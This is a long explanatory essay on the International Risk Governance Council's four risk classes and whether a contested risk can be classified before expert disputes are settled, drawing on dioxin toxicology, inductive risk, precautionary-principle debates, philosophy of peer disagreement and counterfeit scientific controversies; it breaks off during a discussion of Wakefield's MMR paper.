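# Whether a contested risk can be assigned a governance class before the dispute is settled

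## The four governance classes and what each one sets in motion

Risk governance is the study and practice of how societies handle risks. It covers who gathers information about a possible harm, who interprets it, who decides what to do, and under which rules. Companies, scientists, campaign groups and affected residents all take part alongside government, often with no single authority above them. In this field, a risk is an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something people value. A hazard is the underlying potential for harm, which may never reach anyone.

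Risks differ too much for one procedure to suit them all. Seat belt rules don't need a citizens' panel, and accident statistics are not much help against terrorism. Some frameworks therefore sort risks into types and give each type its own way of assessing, deciding and consulting. But sorting a risk seems to require knowing something about it, and experts may disagree about those facts when the technology is new.

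The main scheme of this kind came from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a nonprofit foundation. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a small group of corporate, government and academic leaders set it up with help from the Swiss government. The council worked in Geneva from 2003 to 2012 and then at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, until it closed in 2023 after struggling to raise money. Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, led the work on its framework and wrote the White Paper it published in 2005. The main text reappeared as a book chapter, *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008).

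Renn divides the handling of a risk into phases. In pre-assessment, the people involved settle what the problem is. In appraisal, scientists estimate the harm and study what the public worries about. Characterisation and evaluation lead to a judgement on whether the risk is tolerable, and management follows. Renn also sorts risks into four governance classes: simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous. This sorting goes back to a 2002 paper by Andreas Klinke and Renn, and to a 2000 report by the German advisory council on global environmental change. Renn cites the paper for the distinction between complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, and for the idea that precaution is mainly about avoiding irreversible steps.

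### The four classes

A simple risk has clear causes, little uncertainty and undisputed values. Car accidents are the standard example. They happen so often, and their causes are so obvious, that analysts can check their predictions against the record. Renn also lists known food and health risks and natural disasters that recur regularly. Agencies handle such risks by routine. They have statistics to work from and a goal already set by law, so they only have to choose cost-effective measures and enforce them. IRGC (2017), in a revised introduction to the framework, gives compulsory seat belts and aircraft flight recorders as typical results.

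A risk is complex when its causal links are hard to identify or quantify. Several causes may act together, effects may appear long after exposure, or individuals may respond differently to the same dose. Renn's examples include sophisticated chemical plants, the combined effects of toxic substances, and large interconnected infrastructures. Hospitals, for instance, depend on the power grid, and the grid depends on its energy supply, so a failure in one can spread to the others.

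Experts may disagree sharply about a complex risk, but the agency assumes that more expert work will help, so it first seeks their best available estimate. It can, for example, pool existing studies statistically in a meta-analysis, or run a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The agency then weighs costs and benefits much as it would for a simple risk. Meanwhile, engineers and regulators add a safety margin to whatever the hazard might affect, using redundant safety devices or safety factors. Renn puts these factors at 10 to 100 for exposure at work and 100 to 1,000 for exposure of the public.

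An uncertain risk is one whose likelihood or extent remains unknown, or very poorly known, after assessment. Renn's examples are terrorism and sabotage, earthquakes, pollutants whose possible health effects are too small to reach statistical significance, and the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species into the environment. A risk belongs in this class rather than the complex one if more research would not close the gap in knowledge. Renn distinguishes uncertainty that research can reduce, such as errors in extrapolating from animals to humans, from uncertainty that it cannot. He puts plain ignorance in the irreducible group, which is odd because research can often reduce ignorance. A regulator who expects research to supply the missing knowledge would keep the risk in the complex class, while one who does not would call it uncertain.

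For uncertain risks, Renn prescribes precaution. While the size of the risk is unknown, society should proceed in small steps, contain the activity, monitor it closely, and keep the option to stop or reverse it. This is milder than what the word often means in public debate, a ban until somebody proves safety. Because managers have no usable risk estimate, they use properties of the hazard that are easier to establish as proxies, such as how long a substance persists and how widely it spreads.

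Renn pairs precaution with resilience, the capacity to withstand surprises. A society gains resilience by having several means to the same end, or emergency services that can cope with an event nobody planned for. Safety factors and redundant devices, by contrast, protect against threats that engineers can identify in advance.

Renn wants the main parties to agree on how much ignorance they will accept in exchange for a given benefit, because too much precaution stalls useful innovations and too little exposes society to unpleasant surprises. IRGC took this line on synthetic biology, the design of biological systems not found in nature. It argues that regulators should look for a balance between benefits and threats rather than simply prohibit or restrict every development that carries uncertainty.

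An ambiguous risk, in the IRGC's sense, is one whose accepted assessment results allow several legitimate readings or value judgements. Renn concedes that the word may mislead, because some analysts use "ambiguity" for probabilities that nobody can estimate, which in his scheme is a form of uncertainty. His leading example of an ambiguous risk is genetically modified food. In the surveys he cites, people doubted that Western countries with plenty of conventional food needed it, disliked losing control over what they ate, and had moral objections to tampering with nature. These concerns worried them more than whether the economic benefits outweighed the health risks.

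No toxicology study answers those objections. More knowledge may reduce uncertainty but does not necessarily reduce ambiguity, according to *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, a later restatement of the framework. The remedy is broad public deliberation, in which people can challenge every part of the case, including whether they are dealing with a risk at all or disagreeing about how they want to live. Organisers hope for consensus or, failing that, enough mutual tolerance to reach a decision.

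| Governance class | State of knowledge | Example | What follows | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Causes clear, values undisputed | Car accidents | Routine regulation | Technical standards, risk-benefit analysis, labelling |
| Complex | Causal links hard to trace or quantify | Interconnected infrastructures | Expert consensus-seeking | Delphi exercises, meta-analysis, safety factors |
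| Uncertain | Likelihood or extent unknown after assessment | Terrorism | Precaution and resilience | Containment, close monitoring, flexible responses |
| Ambiguous | Results accepted, their meaning or value contested | Genetically modified food | Broad public deliberation | Conflict resolution, public forums |

IRGC says risks most often combine more than one class, and it advises managers to let the dominant characteristic decide how widely they consult. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* has a more definite rule, but someone must first judge whether a risk's complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity are each low or high. Low scores on all three make a risk "linear", the newer word for simple. A risk that is high only on complexity goes to the experts. High uncertainty with low ambiguity leads to precaution, and high ambiguity leads to public deliberation whatever the level of uncertainty.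 Passive smoking scores high on ambiguity although it is neither very complex nor very uncertain. Nuclear energy scores high on complexity and ambiguity and fairly low on uncertainty.

### A state of knowledge, not a property of the hazard

Renn writes that complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity relate to "the state and quality of knowledge available", not to intrinsic characteristics of the hazard or the risk. Classing cars as simple and power grids as complex therefore describes the knowledge available about their risks.

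His examples support this. He classes natural disasters that recur regularly as simple risks, but earthquakes as uncertain ones. Analysts can calculate the risk from a river that floods every few years because they have a record of past floods, while they may have hardly any record for a fault line. He also puts genetically modified organisms in two classes, treating their long-term effect on the environment as an uncertain risk and their use in food as an ambiguous one. The organisms may be the same in both cases, but people are asking different questions about them, and the available answers differ in quality.

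A risk can therefore change class even when the hazard stays the same. Renn warns that risks that look simple often turn out to be more complex, uncertain or ambiguous than first assessed, and advises regulators to revisit them regularly.

The description fits ambiguity less well than the other two. A dispute about whether people should tamper with nature comes from differing values, not from gaps in knowledge of genetics. The framework can accommodate ambiguity because appraisal includes what Renn calls concern assessment, in which social scientists use surveys, focus groups and similar methods to find out what different groups associate with a risk. They can establish that a conflict of values exists and roughly who is on which side, but they cannot resolve it.

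### Class and tolerability

The tolerability verdict, which is the judgement about whether to put up with a risk, is separate from the governance class. IRGC defines a risk as acceptable if further reduction is unnecessary, tolerable if its benefits justify pursuing it as long as people take steps to reduce it, and intolerable if no such steps would be enough. Renn shows these three outcomes as traffic-light colours on a chart that plots the extent of the consequences against their probability, with red in the corner where severe harm is likely.

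A simple risk can fall anywhere on that chart, and Renn explicitly warns against equating simple risks with small or negligible ones. For example, a gas heater that leaks carbon monoxide into bedrooms poses a simple but intolerable risk. Everyone understands the cause, doctors can predict the deaths, and nobody thinks the warmth is worth them. The regulator can therefore take the heater off the market without convening anyone.

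IRGC's example of an acceptable risk, by contrast, is the Internet of Things, the everyday objects connected to networks. IRGC calls the balance of risk and benefit very complex and liable to change, but users for now accept the danger of hacking in exchange for convenience. Countries can even agree on what is known about a risk and still reach opposite decisions. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, many governments suspended or phased out nuclear power, while others continued to support new plants.

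A risk's class and the verdict on whether it is tolerable are partly linked, though. Renn expects his management strategies to matter mostly for risks that are tolerable or whose tolerability is disputed, because clearly acceptable and clearly intolerable risks are fairly easy to deal with. The class also affects who decides whether a risk is tolerable. Class and verdict are harder to separate for ambiguous risks, because disagreement about whether a risk is tolerable is one of the things that make it ambiguous.

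### The same substance in two classes

Suppose that drinking water contains traces of an industrial chemical mixed with traces of several others. Some toxicologists suspect that the mixture is harmful, but population studies find no statistically significant effect. This case fits two of Renn's classes. He lists combined effects of potentially toxic substances among the complex risks, and possible effects of pollutants below the threshold of statistical significance among the uncertain ones.

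If the agency classifies the chemical as complex, the scientists on the assessment team have the most say in judging whether its risk is tolerable. Renn advises this when complexity is high and the remaining uncertainty is low. The team pools the studies, debates how harm rises with dose, and arrives at a best estimate. The agency then uses that estimate to set a limit that includes a safety factor. Until then, the manufacturer can carry on much as before, and anyone who wants a restriction has to wait for an estimate that supports it.

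If the same chemical is classed as uncertain, the agency's risk managers lead, together with the manufacturer, the water companies and the people who drink the water. They don't need to wait for the estimate. If the chemical persists for decades and spreads through groundwater, that can be enough to justify containing it now. A manufacturer who wants to sell more of it must then help produce the knowledge that would justify the next step. In effect, this shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, though the shift results from the tools and isn't a separate rule.

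The timetables also differ. Work on a complex risk ends when the experts' results pass into routine regulation. Precaution starts earlier and may never finish, because the agency has to keep monitoring and adjusting for as long as the ignorance lasts. Although both sides have read the same studies, the manufacturer will presumably argue for "complex" and the chemical's opponents for "uncertain".

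Renn wants a screening board of assessors, managers and stakeholders to sort risks into classes before assessment starts, because the class determines how the assessment will run. He allows for re-sorting as new data come in. In the 2017 revision, IRGC places the sorting after appraisal, when the assessors have gathered the knowledge they use to sort.

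## The circularity argument and whether it succeeds

Renn's demand that the screening board sort risks "before the assessment procedures start" runs into a difficulty. The classes describe how much people know about a risk, and assessment is how they find that out. If experts already disagree about the risk, the board seems to need the answer before anyone has looked into the question properly. Written out in steps, the argument is:

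1. A risk's class determines the procedure by which people assess it.
2. People carry out that procedure to establish the state of knowledge about the risk.
3. The state of knowledge determines the class.
4. Experts on a contested risk disagree about the state of knowledge.
5. So nobody can justify a class without results that have to wait for a class, and nobody can start from agreed knowledge instead, because there isn't any.

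If this works, a board with a contested risk in front of it can only guess or take a side.

The circularity argument combines three objections that need separate answers. The first is that the class comes before the assessment that would justify it. The second is that the criteria for the classes include facts that the experts dispute. The third is that deciding how much uncertainty counts as "low" requires a value judgment about how bad a mistake would be.

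### Timing

The complaint about timing is the easiest to answer, but uncertain risks make it harder because a board that calls a risk uncertain at the start of an assessment is predicting what will still be unknown at the end.

IRGC's 2017 revision avoids the forecast by sorting risks after appraisal, but then the class can no longer guide the appraisal. In the case of the drinking water that contains traces of several industrial chemicals, the toxicologists have chosen their tests and the agency has decided whether to ask residents what worries them before anyone classifies the mixture. Renn's early sorting was meant to shape those choices.

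Renn's solution is to let the class change as data come in. He describes risk management as a loop in which people often return to earlier steps, and he says that the steps of pre-assessment, which include the sorting, don't always come before assessment. That is hard to reconcile with his demand that the sorting come first, but letting the class change is sensible because an initial class requires only enough knowledge to choose a first step.

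Hospitals sort patients this way. A triage nurse uses signs such as pulse and breathing before any doctor has made a diagnosis, and the doctor moves a patient who turns out to be sicker than he looked. This works because the nurse can take a pulse without knowing the disease. A screening board likewise needs signs it can check before the dispute is settled. The screening criteria Renn suggests include a hazard's potential for harm, its persistence and its spread, but these mostly indicate how severe the harm could be. They don't indicate how well anyone understands the risk, since a chemical that lasts for decades may have been studied thoroughly or hardly at all.

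A wrong first class can also be hard to notice. If an agency treats a risk as simple, its staff enforce the existing standard and count accidents. They don't survey people about their moral objections, so they are unlikely to learn that the risk is ambiguous. Letting the class change only helps if someone occasionally looks for what the current procedure leaves out.

### Evidence

Even with unlimited time, the board must apply the criteria, which depend on facts about the hazard. For instance, whether a risk counts as complex or uncertain depends on whether more research would help, and experts may dispute that as fiercely as any other question.

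In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas describes a dispute in research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. The dispute shows the difficulty, although she uses it for another purpose. In a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years at 1, 10 or 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, with 50 female rats at each dose. Liver tumours were clearly more common at the two higher doses, but the rats at the lowest dose did not differ significantly from those that got no dioxin.

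Toxicologists disagreed about whether this meant that the lowest dose was safe. Many start from the maxim that the dose makes the poison, so that every poison has some harmless dose. Research on radiation suggests otherwise for cancer, because a single particle can damage a single cell and start a tumour, however unlikely that is. Dioxin fits neither model neatly, because it appears to promote the growth of cells that have already mutated but not to cause mutations itself. Critics of the safe dose also pointed out that 50 rats were too few to show whether the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred.

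Asked to classify the risk, a toxicologist who believes in a safe dose will probably call it simple, or at most complex, because the cause is known and the regulator can set a limit with a safety factor. A colleague who doubts the safe dose will say that nobody knows the likelihood of harm at the low doses most people encounter. The colleague may add that nobody is going to find out by testing more animals, since a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s, and call the risk uncertain. Both have read the same study, and their disagreement about the classification restates their disagreement about whether there is a safe dose.

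Renn partly anticipates this. He lists the model for extrapolating from high doses to low ones, including whether to assume a threshold, among the conventions to settle in pre-assessment. He says such conventions reflect a consensus among experts or come out of joint work between assessors and managers. In the dioxin case there was no consensus, so a board that adopted either convention about the threshold would have taken a side before the assessment began.

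### Values

Even a board that agrees on all the facts must decide whether the remaining uncertainty is low or high. Philosophers of science have a well-developed argument that this decision can't be purely factual.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts by observing that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

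The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". A short calculation shows how it affects classification. Let p be the probability that a risk is as well understood as it looks. Let M be the loss from giving routine treatment to a risk that is not, and F the loss from taking precautions against one that is. Routine treatment has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)M is less than pF, that is, when p is greater than M/(M + F). If both mistakes are equally bad, the board needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second, it needs to be more than 99 per cent sure.

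Two board members can therefore agree that p is 90 per cent and still choose different classes, because one is worried about a few cases of illness and the other about thousands. The experts usually disagree about how bad the harm could be, which is one of the things that assessment should establish. So the board can't say whether uncertainty is low without taking some view on a question it has not yet sent to the assessors.

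Douglas argues that such judgements enter much earlier, while scientists are still collecting data. Pathologists have examined the same liver slides from the Dow study at least three times: for the original report, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists on the 1990 team had new standards but still couldn't agree, so they voted, and their article described four votes out of seven as a consensus.

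Counting every borderline slide as cancer may overstate dioxin's danger and make industry pay for unnecessary regulation, while counting none of them may endanger public health. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, but here the livers from the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning, so an expert could recognise them. Most of the borderline cases were also in those groups. When a board asks how much uncertainty remains about dioxin, the numbers it receives already depend on someone's decisions about which error is worse.

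Some philosophers think that scientists can stay out of this by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting others decide what to do about it. Rudner replies that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires a decision about the evidence. This reply is not entirely convincing, since a scientist can give a wide range and commit to very little. Douglas has a better answer, which is that the public never sees choices like the ones about the slides and so can't make them instead.

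Inductive risk applies to a screening board that assigns governance classes, even if the scientists who advise it can avoid the problem. The board can't just report that a chemical is 60 per cent complex and 40 per cent uncertain, because the agency needs to know which procedure to start. The board has to accept one description and reject the others.

### Recording the dispute instead of settling it

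A good reply to the circularity argument is that people can see that toxicologists disagree about dioxin without knowing who is right. Toxicologists publish opposing papers, testify against each other and vote four to three. If the board classifies the risk by that disagreement, it can act before the experts settle the dispute and without taking a side.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. On the usual reading of the framework,

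class = f(K),

where K is the state of knowledge about the hazard and f is the rule that turns it into a class. Camp A believes that K is one thing and camp B believes that it is another. For the chemicals in the drinking water, A may think that a few more studies will reveal how the mixture acts, while B thinks that no feasible study will. Both apply the same rule f, and A gets "complex" where B gets "uncertain". The reply replaces this with

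class = h(spread of views in S),

where S is a group of experts and h is a rule that turns the spread of their views into a class. Both camps can look at the same group, find the same spread and arrive at the same class. They do have to agree on who belongs in S, which is a problem of its own.

Parts of the existing frameworks already work like this. Renn's pre-assessment includes checking whether there is agreement about the relevance of evidence. *Uncertain Safety* (2009), a report by the Dutch government's Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), adopts the same four classes. It describes simple risks as those where the knowledge has reached textbooks and handbooks, and complex risks as those where the knowledge is still in the scientific literature and researchers are arguing about the details. Someone could check where the knowledge is published without having an opinion on the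 toxicology.

The board cannot infer a risk's class from expert disagreement alone, because disagreement is common in at least two classes. Renn says that "major scientific dissent" often accompanies complex risks, for example over how harm rises with dose. Experts also give widely different estimates for uncertain risks, where there is little knowledge to constrain them. To choose between the two classes, the board must return to the evidence and determine whether research could end the disagreement. Camps A and B in the drinking-water case disagree about whether it could.

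Renn recommends that if attempts to resolve a complex risk end with experts acknowledging wide margins of uncertainty, managers should switch to the tools for uncertain risks. The board can therefore start with expert work and see what happens, without first forecasting the outcome. However, this procedure is not neutral in its effects, because the delay benefits the chemical's manufacturer.

### Two meanings of "ambiguous"

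Whether every heated dispute belongs in the ambiguous class depends on which definition the board uses. Renn's definition applies only when people accept the assessment results. WRR's covers controversy about the "nature and magnitude of the risk", so the results themselves may be in dispute.

Two boards could agree on every fact about the dispute over low doses of dioxin and still start different procedures if they used different definitions. Under Renn's definition, the risk is not ambiguous, because toxicologists had no accepted result to interpret, so it is left to expert work or precaution. Under WRR's definition, it is ambiguous, and the recommended response is a broad debate with interest groups and citizens.

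Renn isn't consistent about this either. Later in the White Paper, he describes one kind of ambiguity as being about evidence, not values, and he cites climate change as a risk where both are in dispute. WRR admits that ambiguous and uncertain risks overlap when the dispute is among scientists.

Real controversies tend to mix the two. In the debate about genetically modified crops, people argued about health effects, farmers' dependence on seed companies and whether humans should cross species boundaries. WRR's broad definition suits such a debate as a whole. But finding out whether dioxin has a safe dose is work for toxicologists rather than a citizens' panel, and their expertise doesn't extend to how people should feel about crossing species boundaries. Renn's narrower definition is more useful for choosing a procedure because it separates disputes that evidence might settle from those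 it can't.

### Camps that think the matter is closed

A further difficulty is that many people in a dispute think it is already settled. Suppose one group of toxicologists considers it proved that the drinking water is harmful, and another considers it proved that the water is harmless. Both believe that the causes are clear and that little uncertainty remains. If nobody disputes the values either, both groups will call the risk simple. They will disagree only about whether it is tolerable, with one group wanting the chemicals removed immediately and the other wanting everyone to stop worrying.

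So premise 4 of the circularity argument needs a qualification, because a first-order dispute doesn't always produce a classification dispute. In this case, the rule f gives a unanimous result. But that result is absurd, because it puts a bitterly contested risk in the class for uncontested ones, and the agency would follow a routine with no step for resolving the conflict.

Rule h avoids this, since anyone can see that the toxicologists disagree. Both groups will still object. They can accept that others disagree with them but deny that those people have shown the question to be open. The group that considers the harm proved will hear "uncertain" as an excuse for delay, and the other group will hear it as a licence for needless restrictions. A board can reasonably answer that it is recording a disagreement and has not judged the question to be open. That answer would be more persuasive if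 the class were only a record, but in practice the class also determines what the manufacturer may do next year.

The board also needs a cut-off for how much dissent counts as a dispute. The pathologists who read the rat slides treated a four-to-three vote as a consensus, but another board might call it an even split. If one expert in fifty disagrees, many people would say there is no real dispute, unless the dissenter is warning of a catastrophe. This is inductive risk again, because how much dissent should count depends on how much harm ignoring it could do. Still, a cut-off for dissent is easier to handle than a judgement about dioxin, because the board can set it for all hazards before anyone knows which camp it will favour in a particular case.

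The reply shows that a well-documented dispute among relevant experts is enough to keep a risk out of the simple class, whoever turns out to be right. It doesn't show which of the other three classes the board should choose. To decide that, the board needs either more information about the dispute or a default rule, set in advance, for what to do while the class is in doubt.

### The same problem in the precautionary principle

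Philosophers have found a closely related problem in the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should sometimes act against a serious threat without waiting for conclusive evidence. Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (2015) formulates it as a rule that authorities should apply a remedy if the possible damage is severe enough and the evidence that an activity would cause it is strong enough. To apply this rule, someone has to decide that both conditions hold while the evidence is still incomplete. A screening board makes a similar judgment when it classifies a risk as uncertain, because that classification leads to precaution in Renn's framework.

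The standard of evidence can hardly be the same for every threat. In a later reply to a critic, Carter and Peterson imagine an experimental nuclear reactor whose meltdown would kill ten people in one case and ten billion in another. Weaker evidence should surely be enough to stop the reactor in the second case. But if the standard depends on how severe the damage is, someone must judge the severity, and people with different interests will judge it differently. For example, a road in Alaska might wipe out a species of salmon, which matters a great deal to the environmental regulator and much less to the construction company.

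Carter and Peterson consider several ways to choose between such views and reject them all. If one alarmed party is enough to trigger precaution, nearly every activity will trigger it. If everyone's rating counts equally, Carter and Peterson expect the average to stay about the same whatever the real damage, because developers always understate the damage and environmental agencies have reasons to overstate it. Letting the choice vary with the context only raises the question of who chooses in which context.

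Steglich-Petersen argues in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle* that this problem is not new. Any policy that weighs costs and benefits requires a decision about whose interests count, and political institutions exist to make that decision. Once they have made it, the standard of evidence follows without any further decision. Carter and Peterson reply that the difficulty lies in formulating the principle, not in applying it, because a rule is incomplete without a way to determine severity.

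Steglich-Petersen seems to have the stronger argument about values. The objection to averaging assumes that developers' ratings hardly respond to the actual damage, which is believable for salmon but not for ten billion deaths. But a screening board also faces disputes about facts, which his answer doesn't cover. The regulator and the construction company agree about what would happen to the salmon and disagree about how much it matters. When experts disagree about whether a technology could kill ten people or ten billion, a parliament can't find the right number by weighing interests and can only decide which one to act on for now.

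Carter and Peterson raise another puzzle, about risks too small to bother with. Suppose that an expert puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but is only 1 per cent confident in that estimate. Multiplying the two gives one in a hundred billion, so the less confident the expert is, the safer the substance appears, which is clearly wrong. Multiplying the confidence by the chance that the substance is safe instead gives a safety of about 1 per cent, and low confidence then counts against the substance, as it should. Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer this second calculation. Steglich-Petersen thinks there is one, because many versions of the principle require those who propose an activity to show that it is safe. Carter and Peterson reply that this requirement only determines who must provide the information, not how to combine it.

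Both calculations leave out what happens if the estimate is wrong. Let q be the confidence in the estimate, r the estimated risk, and s the risk if the estimate is mistaken. The overall risk is then

qr + (1 − q)s.

Multiplying q by r sets s to zero, which assumes that there is no danger if the estimate is mistaken. If q is instead multiplied by the chance of safety, s is set to one, and a mistaken estimate is assumed to mean certain harm. Neither assumption is plausible. If s is one in a thousand, the overall risk in the example is just under one in a thousand, and the expert's figure of one in a billion makes almost no difference.

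Steglich-Petersen comes close to this point when he observes that low confidence raises the overall risk only if one already assumes danger. Carter and Peterson justify that assumption by saying that most risks that reach public debate are not negligible, in effect a rough estimate of s. For a contested risk, however, s is likely to be what the experts dispute, so an agency has to take its value from one of the camps or from a default rule. Requiring the manufacturer to demonstrate safety is one such rule and can be a good one, but it contains no information about the substance.

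Peterson has also proposed an approach that gives disagreement a larger role. According to Elkin's *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson treats precaution as a rule about what to believe, not how to act, and thinks a principle about expert disagreement underlies it. Anyone who applies such a rule still has to decide which experts count.

### When the circle is vicious

Whether the circularity is a real obstacle depends on what people want from the class. It is vicious if the class is final and nobody can justify it without answering the first-order question. Suppose a law gives the agency one chance to file the drinking-water mixture as complex or uncertain. To choose correctly, the agency would have to know, before doing further research, whether that research will reveal how the mixture acts. It would have to guess, and nobody could change the class later.

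If the class is provisional, the same loop is ordinary iteration. The board sees that toxicologists disagree and rules out "simple". Under a default rule, it starts with, say, "complex", and the agency pools the existing studies and commissions a few more. If the estimates are still as far apart after two years, the board moves the mixture to "uncertain". It never has to know which toxicologists are right. It does have to choose the default and the two-year period, and people can fairly object to those choices because they favour somebody. But these are choices about delay and caution, and the board can defend them without claiming to know what the mixture does.

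Being allowed to revise a classification is not enough by itself. If the board had classified the mixture as simple and the agency had stopped collecting data, no new evidence would have emerged to prompt a revision.

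## Which expert disputes should count

A board that classifies a risk by the spread of expert opinion has to choose the experts first. If it consults only the manufacturer's toxicologists about a chemical in drinking water, it will probably hear that no serious expert is worried. If it consults everyone with an opinion, it will find a dispute about almost any hazard, and almost no risk will count as simple. The board can't just pick the experts who are right, because the dispute is about who is right. It has to decide whom to trust or ignore for reasons that don't depend on the answer.

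### Judging opponents on independent grounds

Philosophers have studied this problem for individuals, asking how far people should change their minds when someone equally competent disagrees with them. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends equally good at judging horse races. After one race, one friend is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should think the other equally likely to be right. Suppose instead that one friend could reasonably stay 70 per cent confident of being right after every such disagreement. Elga calls it absurd that this friend would have to conclude, after many races and without checking any results, that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge.

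Circumstances can still give a reason to trust one side more than the other. A friend who can't think clearly in hot weather deserves less trust on a hot day. But someone must be able to make this judgement without working through the disputed question. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* turns this requirement into a principle called Independence, under which people should assess an opponent's credentials in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" their own initial belief.

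Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, describes a spectator at a music contest who thinks Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man in the next seat disagrees, and turns out to be Aksel's father. The spectator can discount his opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which is true whoever played better. Discounting it because Kirsten obviously won would beg the question.

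A screening board can use Independence without accepting everything Elga says about belief, because it only has to decide which experts to count. Under Independence, a board member who believes that dioxin has a safe dose can't exclude a toxicologist for doubting it, but could fairly exclude one who has never worked on dioxin or who was paid to express the doubt.

But accusations of bias can pass this test too easily. Christensen supposes that economists are evenly divided on whether a higher minimum wage helps poor Americans. A supporter may discount the sceptical economists because economists are well-off and unconstrained employment benefits the well-off. An opponent may discount the favourable ones because universities tend to hire liberals. Neither argument depends on what the minimum wage does, and each is convenient for the person making it. Christensen warns that people are likely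 to overestimate the strength of such grounds. A board could guard against this by writing down its rules on money and affiliation before it looks at who holds which view.

### When everything nearby is disputed too

In an example from Elga, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann can set aside her own reasoning about abortion when she judges how reliable Beth is, as Elga asks. But they have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't have to treat her as equally likely to be right. If they had disagreed about a multiplication problem, Ann could have judged Beth by her training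 and her past arithmetic.

Elga welcomes this result because it means that people needn't give up every controversial opinion they hold, but it makes a screening board's work harder. Toxicologists who disagree about a safe dose of dioxin may also disagree about which slides show cancer and what tumours in rats mean for humans. Each camp can then argue, without mentioning safe doses, that the other keeps getting things wrong. The board has no experts left if it accepts this argument from both camps, and it has taken a side if it accepts it from only one.

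The board can set aside the whole cluster of disputed questions and judge experts by what both camps still recognise, such as training, careful measurements or a history of admitting errors. Christensen does something similar for philosophers, who have no record of verified answers but can judge one another's command of the literature and skill in argument. Philosophers who agree on one question also often disagree on the next, which makes it hard to believe that all the clever ones are on the same side. A board could look for the same pattern among experts on hazards. If toxicologists who disagree about dioxin often agree about other chemicals, incompetence is a poor explanation of the dispute. If the same people disagree every time, the dispute is more like Ann and Beth's and probably involves values or methods as well as facts. When both camps have credentials but agree on little else,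 the board has no neutral way to rank them. It should count both, which is enough to rule out classifying the risk as "simple".

Sometimes opponents have hardly any common ground. Christensen considers people who deny human evolution because they think a sacred text outranks science. Someone who accepts evolution can't use fossils to show these people that they are unreliable, but has no independent reason to think them reliable either. Christensen's answer is that people have to reconsider only when they have positive, independent reasons to think their opponents competent. A board that adopts this rule can leave such groups out. The rule is less attractive for a new technology, because few people on any side have had time to earn a reputation.

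The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that views like Elga's give too little weight to the evidence itself. In an example that Christensen adapts, the evidence supports only 20 per cent confidence in a claim. One person is 70 per cent confident, another is 90, and they compromise on 80. Neither had a good reason to be so confident, yet splitting the difference seems to make 80 per cent reasonable. Christensen replies that responding correctly to a disagreement is only part of being reasonable and doesn't undo an earlier misreading of the evidence.

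This reply is less helpful to a board that looks only at opinions. If all its experts misread the same study, the board will see close agreement and may call the risk simple, the class in which a mistake is hardest to notice. So a board should look for more than agreement before it classifies a risk as simple.

Kelly also thinks that a long run of disagreements can show that an opponent isn't competent. Christensen accepts this but explains it differently. He says that a long run of disagreements shows that one of the two people is badly unreliable, and each may have been surer of himself than of a stranger from the start. A board watching two strangers argue doesn't start out surer of one than the other, so it learns only that one of them is unreliable. Philosophers are still revising the Independence principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement*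 (2016) presents new counterexamples and a version of the principle designed to avoid them.

### Counterfeit controversies

Sociologists have looked for tests that officials can apply without mastering the science. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer and telling the newspapers. Heavy kiwi eaters come forward with their own cancers, worried citizens demand a ban, and scientists deny the link. The public dispute now involves scientists, but no government should pay for a commission to investigate it.

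Weinel calls this a counterfeit scientific controversy. He draws on work by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans to propose four criteria for a genuine controversy, and he treats a controversy as counterfeit if it fails any of them.

| Criterion | What officials check | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual continuity | Whether the claim is meant to fit existing science as far as possible | A book chapter that blamed HIV on aliens, the Illuminati and the CIA |
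| Expertise | Whether the originator has relevant training, contact with specialists or long practical experience | Thabo Mbeki on the drug AZT |
| Constitutive work | Whether research or systematic observation supports the claim | Andrew Wakefield on the MMR vaccine |
| Explicit argument | Whether specialists are still arguing about it | Joseph Weber on gravitational-wave detectors |

Wakefield, a gastroenterologist, suggested in 1998 that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. He had the expertise to be heard, but his paper described only 12 children, and he and his co-authors wrote that they had not proved an association.

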